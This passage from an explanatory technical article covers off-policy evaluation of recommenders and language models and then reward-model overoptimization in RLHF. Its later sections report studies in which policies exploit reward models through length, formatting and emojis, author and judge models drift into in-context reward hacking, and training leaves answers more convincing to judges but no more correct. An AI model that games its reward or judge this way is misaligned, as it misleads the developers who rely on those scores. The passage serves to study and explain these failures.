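$$V(e)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a e(a|x)\,q(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a b(a|x)\,\frac{e(a|x)}{b(a|x)}\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

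The second form is an average over the old policy's own choices, so n logged records are enough to estimate it:

$$\hat V(e)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e(a_i|x_i)}{b(a_i|x_i)}\,r_i .$$

Statisticians call this importance weighting or inverse propensity scoring. A record gets more weight if the new policy would have made the recorded choice more often than the old one did. In the table, the film service considers a new policy that would mostly offer film C.

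| Film | Chance of an offer, old policy | Chance of an offer, new policy | Weight | Clicks in the log | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 240 | 30 |
| B | 15% | 30% | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 12 | 30 | 360 |

The weighted clicks add up to 510 per 1,000 visitors, which is what the new policy would get on average. But after weighting, just 30 clicks on C make up most of that total, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. The standard error is 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a live trial of the new policy on 1,000 visitors. Matching the live trial's precision would take about 17 times as many logged visitors.

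The method needs accurate action probabilities. If the developers believed that the old policy offered C 10 percent of the time instead of 5, C's weight would fall to 6 and the estimate to 33 percent, the same as the old policy's click rate, so the new policy would appear to be no better. Jadidinejad and colleagues point out that most public recommender datasets contain no randomized recommendations, so researchers have to estimate the probabilities, and weighting each response by a noisy estimate makes the result unstable. They instead use the estimates only to sort responses into groups.

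The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take in the same situation. If the service had never offered C, the formula would have returned 15 percent without any warning. The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1, and in that case it would have been 0.4. A policy that never varies, such as the thermostat in the first section, fails this condition for any replacement that would act differently.

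Finally, the log must record everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) explains why this requirement is a problem for logs of language model use, where people both choose the model and judge its answers. If people with harder problems pick the stronger model and grade it more strictly, the log will make that model look worse than it is.

### From one decision to a sequence

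The same idea extends to whole rollouts. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities of moving from each state to the next. When one divides a run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, the environment's part cancels and leaves

$$\rho=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{e(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)},$$

where H is the number of decisions. Multiplying each run's total reward by its ρ and averaging gives an estimate of the closed-loop score. It corrects for the change in state distribution without any knowledge of how the environment works, which no test in the earlier sections could do.

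Multiplying the weights from each step makes the estimate unreliable for long runs. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the old policy chose that action half the time. Each match doubles a run's weight, and a single mismatch sets it to zero. Over 10 steps, about 10 of 10,000 logged runs match all the way, each with a weight of 1,024. Over 20 steps, the expected number of matching runs is 0.01. About 99 in 100 logs of this size would contain no matching run and give an estimate of zero, while the remaining one would give a single run a weight of more than a million. The estimate is therefore useless for nearly every log, even though it is correct on average over all possible logs.

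How fast this happens depends on how much the policies differ.

| Old policy chose the new policy's action | Matching runs of 10,000, 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 3,487 | 1,216 | 52 | 0.3 |
| 99% of the time | 9,044 | 8,179 | 6,050 | 3,660 |

Researchers have tried to get around the problem by weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it, or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that both methods can still require data that grows as 2^H. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that the first method does not reliably have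 lower variance than the plain version. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), when there are very many states, no method can avoid exponential growth in general without further assumptions about the problem.

One such assumption is that both policies choose among the same routines, each lasting several steps. Guo and colleagues show that, under this assumption, only the choice of each routine needs a weight. If each routine in the 20-step example lasts five steps, each run has four choices, and about 625 of the 10,000 runs match.

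### Adding a model of the reward

Developers can instead train a model $\hat q$ to predict the reward of each action and average its predictions over the new policy's choices. This *direct method* avoids large weights. But Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that developers fit the model without regard to the new policy, so it may be accurate mainly where the old policy acted. Like a policy tested only on logged data, the model may then fail on cases the logs rarely cover.

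A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

$$\hat V_{DR}(e)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a e(a|x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+\frac{e(a_i|x_i)}{b(a_i|x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The doubly robust estimator applies the weights to the model's errors instead of the rewards. Suppose a policy always offers C, whose true click rate is 60 percent. The model predicts 50 percent, and the old policy offered C only 80 percent as often as recorded. The direct method is then off by 10 points and importance weighting by 12. The doubly robust estimate is 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58 percent, an error of 2 points. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias comes from the product of the two errors, so it vanishes if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right.

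One experiment compared the direct method, plain weighting and the doubly robust estimate on nine classification datasets. For each example, it hid the result of every label except one picked at random. The true error rates were known, so each estimate could be checked against them. The direct method was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimate varied less than plain weighting.

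A good model reduces the variance but can't remove it. For the policy in the first table, a perfect model would lower the standard error from 6.6 points to 4.3, and the remaining error comes from chance in the few clicks on C. Guo and colleagues note that over long sequences, such methods either keep a high variance or rely entirely on the model. If no logged run resembles what the new policy would do, there is no data to correct the model with.

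### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting corrects biased exposure, the fault in the previous section's logs, if the old system randomized its choices and recorded their probabilities. It helps much less with slow changes in users. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, an interest took about 490 appearances to harden. If each person's whole history were weighted as a single run, only about 70 of 10,000 histories that long would match, even for two recommenders that agreed on 99 percent of their choices. Weighting each visit separately is far more stable, but it measures the response of people whose tastes the old recommender shaped.

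A different problem arises when a policy's choices for some users affect others. Suppose a navigation app's log contains a few quick trips down a side street, but no day on which the app sent every driver there. Giving those trips more weight cannot show that the street would fill up if the app sent every driver there.

Text is difficult because so many actions are possible. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, or piece of a word. If a new model gives each token of an old answer 95 percent of the probability that the old model gave it, the weight of a 200-token answer (the ratio of its new probability to its old one) is about 0.00004. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) adds that, for agents that work in many steps, an old model gives almost no probability to most of the text a new one would write, so the log hardly covers the new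 model's actions.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) has the new model write answers, scores them with an automated judge, and corrects the judge using human ratings of the old model's answers, so it doesn't need token probabilities. An old answer gets more weight if its meaning, represented as a list of numbers, is close to that of many new answers. In a simulation with little overlap between the two models, this gave smaller errors than importance weighting or doubly robust estimates. It works only if the judge makes similar errors on answers with similar meanings, which is doubtful where one wrong digit ruins an otherwise identical answer. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a model of the environment from the log and running the new agent in it, which avoids extreme weights but requires an accurate simulator.

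### Limits of the live A/B test

The usual remedy is an A/B test, in which a service randomly assigns users to the old or the new policy and compares the averages. The results need no reweighting because real people respond to the new policy, but they can still differ from the effect of a full launch.

Online tests can end too soon to measure long-run effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months. The participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. For example, a study of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of cases. But two months is still short. Platforms also tend to end tests early when the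 effects are large, so the evidence about long-run effects comes disproportionately from tests with smaller effects.

The known cases in which a short-term effect later reversed mostly involve content quality, so they matter for recommenders. When Facebook removed some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment.

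The two groups can also affect each other through shared training data, which Brennan, Lin and colleagues call symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). They examined a test in which a large recommender system promoted recent content in some countries. People in the other countries also watched more recent content, and the increase was larger where their tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if data were leaking between the groups. Training each recommender only on its own group's data stops the leak, but both then have less data than they would after a launch, which may reduce one's performance more than the other's. Assigning whole countries to each group avoids that problem but makes the estimate less precise.

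*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when sharing data between two recommenders reverses the result of a test. Suppose one recommender always offers the film with the best record so far, while another occasionally tries a random one. Alone, the first may get stuck on film A after a few unlucky offers of C, even though C is better. In a shared test, data from the second recommender's trials lead the first to offer C every time. The second keeps losing some clicks to its trials, so the first wins the test and then does worse once it runs alone. If one recommender is worse because it experiments too much, the test still picks the right one. Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If overall performance falls as its share grows, the test probably picked the wrong recommender.

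A test can also measure the wrong outcome accurately. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. The paper recommends counting sessions per user instead, since satisfied people come back. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes a related flaw in averages over active users. If 1,000 users make 10 clicks each, and a change drives away 150 of them while the rest make 11, the average rises but the total falls from 10,000 to 9,350.

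### When the offline comparison is more reliable

Even a test without these faults has random error, and estimates from logs can have less of it. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) simulated tests of two video recommenders using nearly complete records from Kuaishou, so the better recommender was known. In 10,000 trials with fairly similar recommenders, comparing the averages of the two groups picked the worse one 27.49 percent of the time. Importance weighting, using only the first recommender's data, picked the worse one 9.05 percent of the time.

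The offline estimate of the second recommender was less precise than the live one. The explanation is in the variance of a difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A-\hat V_B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat V_A,\hat V_B).$$

In an A/B test, the groups contain different people, so the covariance between the two estimates is zero and their variances add. Offline, both estimates come from the same records. If the visitors in those records happened to click unusually often, both estimates are too high, and most of that error cancels in the comparison.

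In the film service example, suppose a new policy moves 5 percent of offers from A to C, which raises the click rate from 33 to 34.5 percent. With 1,000 visitors in each group, an A/B test estimates the difference with a standard error of 2.1 points and picks the worse policy about 24 percent of the time. With 1,000 logged visitors, the offline estimates of the two policies have a correlation of 0.94. Their difference has a standard error of 0.55 points, and the offline comparison picks the worse policy less than 1 percent of the time. The A/B test is better for the much larger change in the first table, where its standard error is 2.2 points and the offline comparison's is 6.2.

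Konishi and colleagues also found that importance weighting lost its advantage as the recommenders became less similar. They therefore developed an estimate that uses the data from both groups of an A/B test and gives each reward the weight

$$\frac{\pi_A(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)}{\pi_A(a|x)+\pi_B(a|x)},$$

where π_A and π_B are the two recommenders' action probabilities. This weight always lies between −1 and 1, so it can't explode, and actions that both recommenders choose equally often drop out. In the simulation, it reached a 5 percent error rate with 100 to 200 samples, compared with 350 to 400 for the usual averages.

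The simulated users made one decision at a time, had fixed tastes and did not affect each other, and the researchers knew every action probability. Importance weighting is unbiased under those conditions. The result is therefore a good reason to analyze A/B tests differently, but not to replace them where feedback might change the outcome.

### When logs are enough

Before relying on a log, evaluators can check how much of it bears on the new policy. A common rough measure is the effective sample size,

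$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of record i. For the policy that moves 5 percent of offers to C, 1,000 visitors count as about 950. For the one that mostly offers C, they count as 128, and in the 20-step example 10,000 runs usually count as none.

A log is enough to choose between policies if three conditions hold. The old policy must have randomized, with known probabilities, over everything the new one might do. The effective sample must be large enough to detect the difference that matters. Each person's outcome must follow within a few decisions and depend only on how the service treated that person. A small change to a randomized film list can meet all three conditions. A navigation app that reroutes a city can't, however long its log, and neither can a recommender whose main effect is on what people will enjoy next year.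 For systems like these, the log can help rule out poor candidates, but choosing a policy requires a live trial that covers enough people for long enough.

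## Why a reward model misleads once a policy is optimized against it

The direct method in the previous section uses a model of the reward only to evaluate a policy. Developers of language models fit such a model to people's judgments of existing answers, then train the policy to write answers that the model scores highly. Errors in the model then affect what the policy learns, rather than only biasing an estimate of its performance.

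### Training on human preferences

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on good answers that people wrote. The result is the initial policy.
2. Language models generate several answers to each of many prompts, and people choose between them, which is easier than writing an ideal answer.
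3. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

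$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}} .$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88 percent. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

Step 4 then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right].$$

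The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the initial policy π₀. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as π puts more probability on answers that were rare under π₀. The constant τ sets how heavily training penalizes this movement.

A single comparison reveals little about why a person preferred one answer to another. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun, two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, a choice equally consistent with a preference for the right name, for caution or for longer answers.

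### What held-out pairs leave out

Reward models are usually tested on held-out comparisons by counting how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. Reward-model benchmarks use the same measure. If longer answers in the data tend to be better, a model that rewards length will do well on this test. It will also give high scores to a policy that has learned to pad its answers, and the test can miss this problem because it contains few or no padded answers.

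*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces overoptimization to this mismatch. The reward model's errors grow because it stays fixed while the policy changes. The paper lists length, text formatting and emojis among the features that policies exploit. The same kind of shift took the kart to the edge of the track, but here training also rewards the policy for moving toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

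In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, predicted which summary people preferred almost as accurately as a single human. But when the researchers optimized summaries hard enough against a reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### When half the gain is real

A reward model can also mislead when all the answers come from the initial policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model then gives the better of two random answers the higher score 75 percent of the time.

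An answer with a high score probably has both above-average quality and a positive error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive a formula that in this case reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The table shows the expected gains over a random answer.

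| Answers generated | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

The last column adds the rare error from the first section, in which one answer in 1,000 has a quality of −2 but the reward model scores it above every ordinary answer. This error lowers the model's accuracy on random pairs by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little for a test on a few thousand pairs to detect. It also makes little difference to the best of 16. But a set of 1,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one flawed answer, and the program will keep it. The result is then worse on average than picking an answer at random.

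Both columns illustrate Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four forms. *Regressional* Goodhart is selection for random error, as in the third column, and it reduces the gain without reversing it. In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between score and quality breaks down in unusual cases, so quality can fall. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature such as length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so lengthening an answer doesn't improve it. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure.

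A reward model's errors do harm when they are concentrated in answers that optimization can reach. If the model instead overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n loses nothing, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

Regressional effects can be large even when answers are scored against an answer key. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a program tested four rewrites on a fixed set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. The final instructions scored higher on those questions than on held-out ones, by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Both sets were scored with the same answer key, so the inflation came from selecting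 repeatedly on a small sample.

Hu and Tang also measured how much of a winning rewrite's lead over the average rewrite in its round remained on held-out questions. When the lead was first measured on 16 questions, between 1 and 51 percent of it remained, depending on the task and model. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

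### The gold-model experiment

Measuring how quality changes as optimization continues requires a vast number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the gold scores.

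They measured the amount of optimization as the distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$. For best-of-n, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

with natural logarithms. (Wahi points out that this is strictly an upper bound. The true value is lower if the policy often generates the same answer twice.) The gold score R, relative to the initial policy's, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

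$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small distances.

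In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is βd.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as illustrative, not measured, values. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. The KL divergence at that point is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach. The best of 16 provides 79 percent of the peak gain, and the best of 60,000 still provides 93 percent. The gain falls to zero only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion answers. With values like these, the computation needed to generate answers would stop most people long before overoptimization did much harm. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and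 colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

In the earlier example with independent errors, the gain in quality is between 0.91 and 0.94 times d for every n in the table, so the curve is nearly a straight line with β = 0. Random error of that kind flattens the rise but can't cause the fall. Gao and colleagues likewise think that extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for β.

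### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models led to higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes while β fell, as expected if larger models have fewer weaknesses for a policy to find.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times did not improve it.

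Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, even if they differ in size and training data. This finding resembles Waymo's result for driving models of a single design.

With or without the KL penalty used in RLHF, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

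A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Reinforcement learning needed a larger distance d than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimize. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. The same distance therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

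The gold model makes precise measurement possible, but because it defines the truth, it cannot reveal where people's choices may not reflect what they want, for instance when an answer only looks correct. Gao and colleagues also consider their policies, which are versions of GPT-3, too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for more capable policies.

### Collecting new comparisons during training

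DAgger dealt with the kart's drift by asking the expert about situations that the learner had reached. The equivalent in RLHF is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing the distance d into k equal stretches, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same throughout, the gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k .$$

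The last term is the benefit of retraining. The second reward model adds 0.69βd and the third 0.41βd, but the tenth adds only 0.11βd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and the improvements began to level off after about three rounds. A logarithm would produce roughly this pattern, but other explanations could also fit. Starting each round from the original policy was most robust, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

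Huang and colleagues consider full retraining in every round too expensive, so they give the reward model access to the policy's internal states and update only a small part of the reward model as training proceeds. On a standard test of chat answers, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, the method takes its new training pairs from the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest. It can adapt the reward model to new kinds of answers, but unlike DAgger, it adds no new human judgment to correct wrong rankings.

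### Later scaling results

The same curve appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on a summarization task, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to estimate how often people would prefer the model's summary to a human-written one.

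Performance first rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Policies with a loose constraint often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

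Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. They consider answers whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, and its developers have M comparisons, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

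where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about the rest. At best, the policy can pick the best relevant answer among those, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log m}$. Developers should therefore let K grow roughly in line with log M. A hundred times as many comparisons justify about 4.6 more units of divergence.

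To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. $\log M$ did nearly as well, at 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only a quarter.

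These experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, without training a policy. The researchers used the gold scores to find each peak. A developer who sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising, would not know when to stop optimizing.

### A judge inside the loop

Overoptimization can happen without training. In many systems, a language model writes a draft, a language model judges it, and the criticism is fed back for another draft. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to the judge's scores in such a loop.

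The researchers began with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both author and judge, under different instructions, and revised each essay five times. The judge scored every draft from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and both roles had access to earlier rounds. The researchers also had the same model score each draft without access to earlier rounds or influence on later ones. Three people scored each draft by the same criteria, and nobody saw two drafts of the same essay.

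With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop gave the original essays about the same scores as people did but rated the revised drafts much higher than people did. Its scores stayed high even as the human scores fell in the last round. When the same model scored one draft at a time, its scores remained close to the human ones. An open-loop test of the judge on single essays would have shown it to be accurate, even on the drafts it overrated in the loop.

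The gap seems more likely to come from the conversation itself than from blind spots that author and judge share. It appeared when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, it was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that author and judge share the same blind spots, so the revisions drift toward essays that both misjudge. The scores of single drafts fit this explanation poorly, because a draft that exploited a blind spot should also have misled the model outside the loop.

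The effect was smaller with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. By contrast, Pan, Jones and colleagues, in *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, found that neither prompting nor scale solved the related problem of side effects, such as posts that become more toxic as a model revises them to attract attention. A stronger model may judge an essay better and still cause more harm that nobody asked it to avoid.

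In a more recent test of a revision loop, *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6 to draft patents and a separate language-model judge to score each draft and suggest changes over four rounds. The average score of drafts written with little reasoning rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10, compared with 6.33 when they were revised without the judge's feedback. A patent attorney scored 22 drafts an average of 1.85 points lower than the judge did. The two agreed fairly well on which drafts had better figures, but hardly at all on which had stronger claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects.

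That difference of 1.85 points could be a constant bias that existed before any revision. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of policies trained on a judge's checklist scores, distinguishes constant bias from an effect of optimization by having a second, stronger judge from another model family score the policy every 20 training steps. A constant bias in either judge shifts all its scores equally, so it can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, observed such a fall in the gold judge's rating of one policy, from 803 to 501 late in training.

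*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked against a key. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated answers, judged them without the key, and was then trained on its own verdicts using DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. This inflation did not occur in a control run that used the answer key as the reward.

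The answers themselves had become misleading, unlike in the essay experiment. Judges from two other model families, which were not used in training, also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers afterwards. Even requiring all three families to agree let through 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent before training.

Zhou also gives a reason why stronger models may show smaller gaps. Let A be the share of answers that are correct, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and N the share of correct answers that it rejects. The difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is then

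$$(1-A)F-AN \;\le\; 1-A .$$

A policy that makes few mistakes gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. In a test where it could reason, its initial accuracy was 84 percent and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. *SpecBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the tests they could see. Stronger models did better on hidden tests, but even the strongest passed a smaller share of those than of the visible ones.

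Changing how the judge worked made more difference than adding judges. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution while checking an answer, it accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own solution before using the proposed answer, it accepted 1.2 percent. Using these verdicts as the training reward also prevented the inflation. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem itself, which this model could do about 93 percent of the time when allowed to reason. It also requires a problem with a single solution, which an essay doesn't have.

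## Whether reward model tests predict the trained model's behavior

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, meaning how often it gives the highest score to the answer labeled best. In the widely used RewardBench, each prompt has two answers, so guessing yields 50 percent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists further benchmarks for long documents, images and individual users' wishes.

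All of these are open-loop evaluations. A closed-loop evaluation would train a policy against the reward model and evaluate that policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the gold standard in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, but consider it too expensive for routine use. They trained policies once, had people on a crowdsourcing platform compare the results, and looked for the less expensive measures that best predicted those comparisons. Several other groups have since tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance, and found correlations ranging from strong to none.

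### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when they optimized it against the proxy instead of the true reward. They kept the starting policy and training settings the same.

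The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Based on Kendall's τ, ranking policies by reward model accuracy would put about 83 percent of pairs in the right order for best-of-n and 73 percent for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the result, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

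Reward models with equal accuracy would produce equal gains if their errors were independent random noise and both quality and noise were normally distributed, as in an example in the previous section. The share of the winning score that is real quality would then be cos²(πa), where a is the reward model's accuracy. That share is 50 percent at an accuracy of 75 percent and 90 percent at an accuracy of 90 percent. Wen and colleagues found reward models that did not fit this pattern. With one choice of ground truth, the true score hardly fell however hard they optimized, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. They suspect that forms of Goodhart's law other than selection for random error contributed.

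Random label errors are also a fairly easy case for a benchmark. In practice, developers choose between reward models that differ in their data and base models, and so probably in systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers. Accuracy may predict less about the effects of these biases.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

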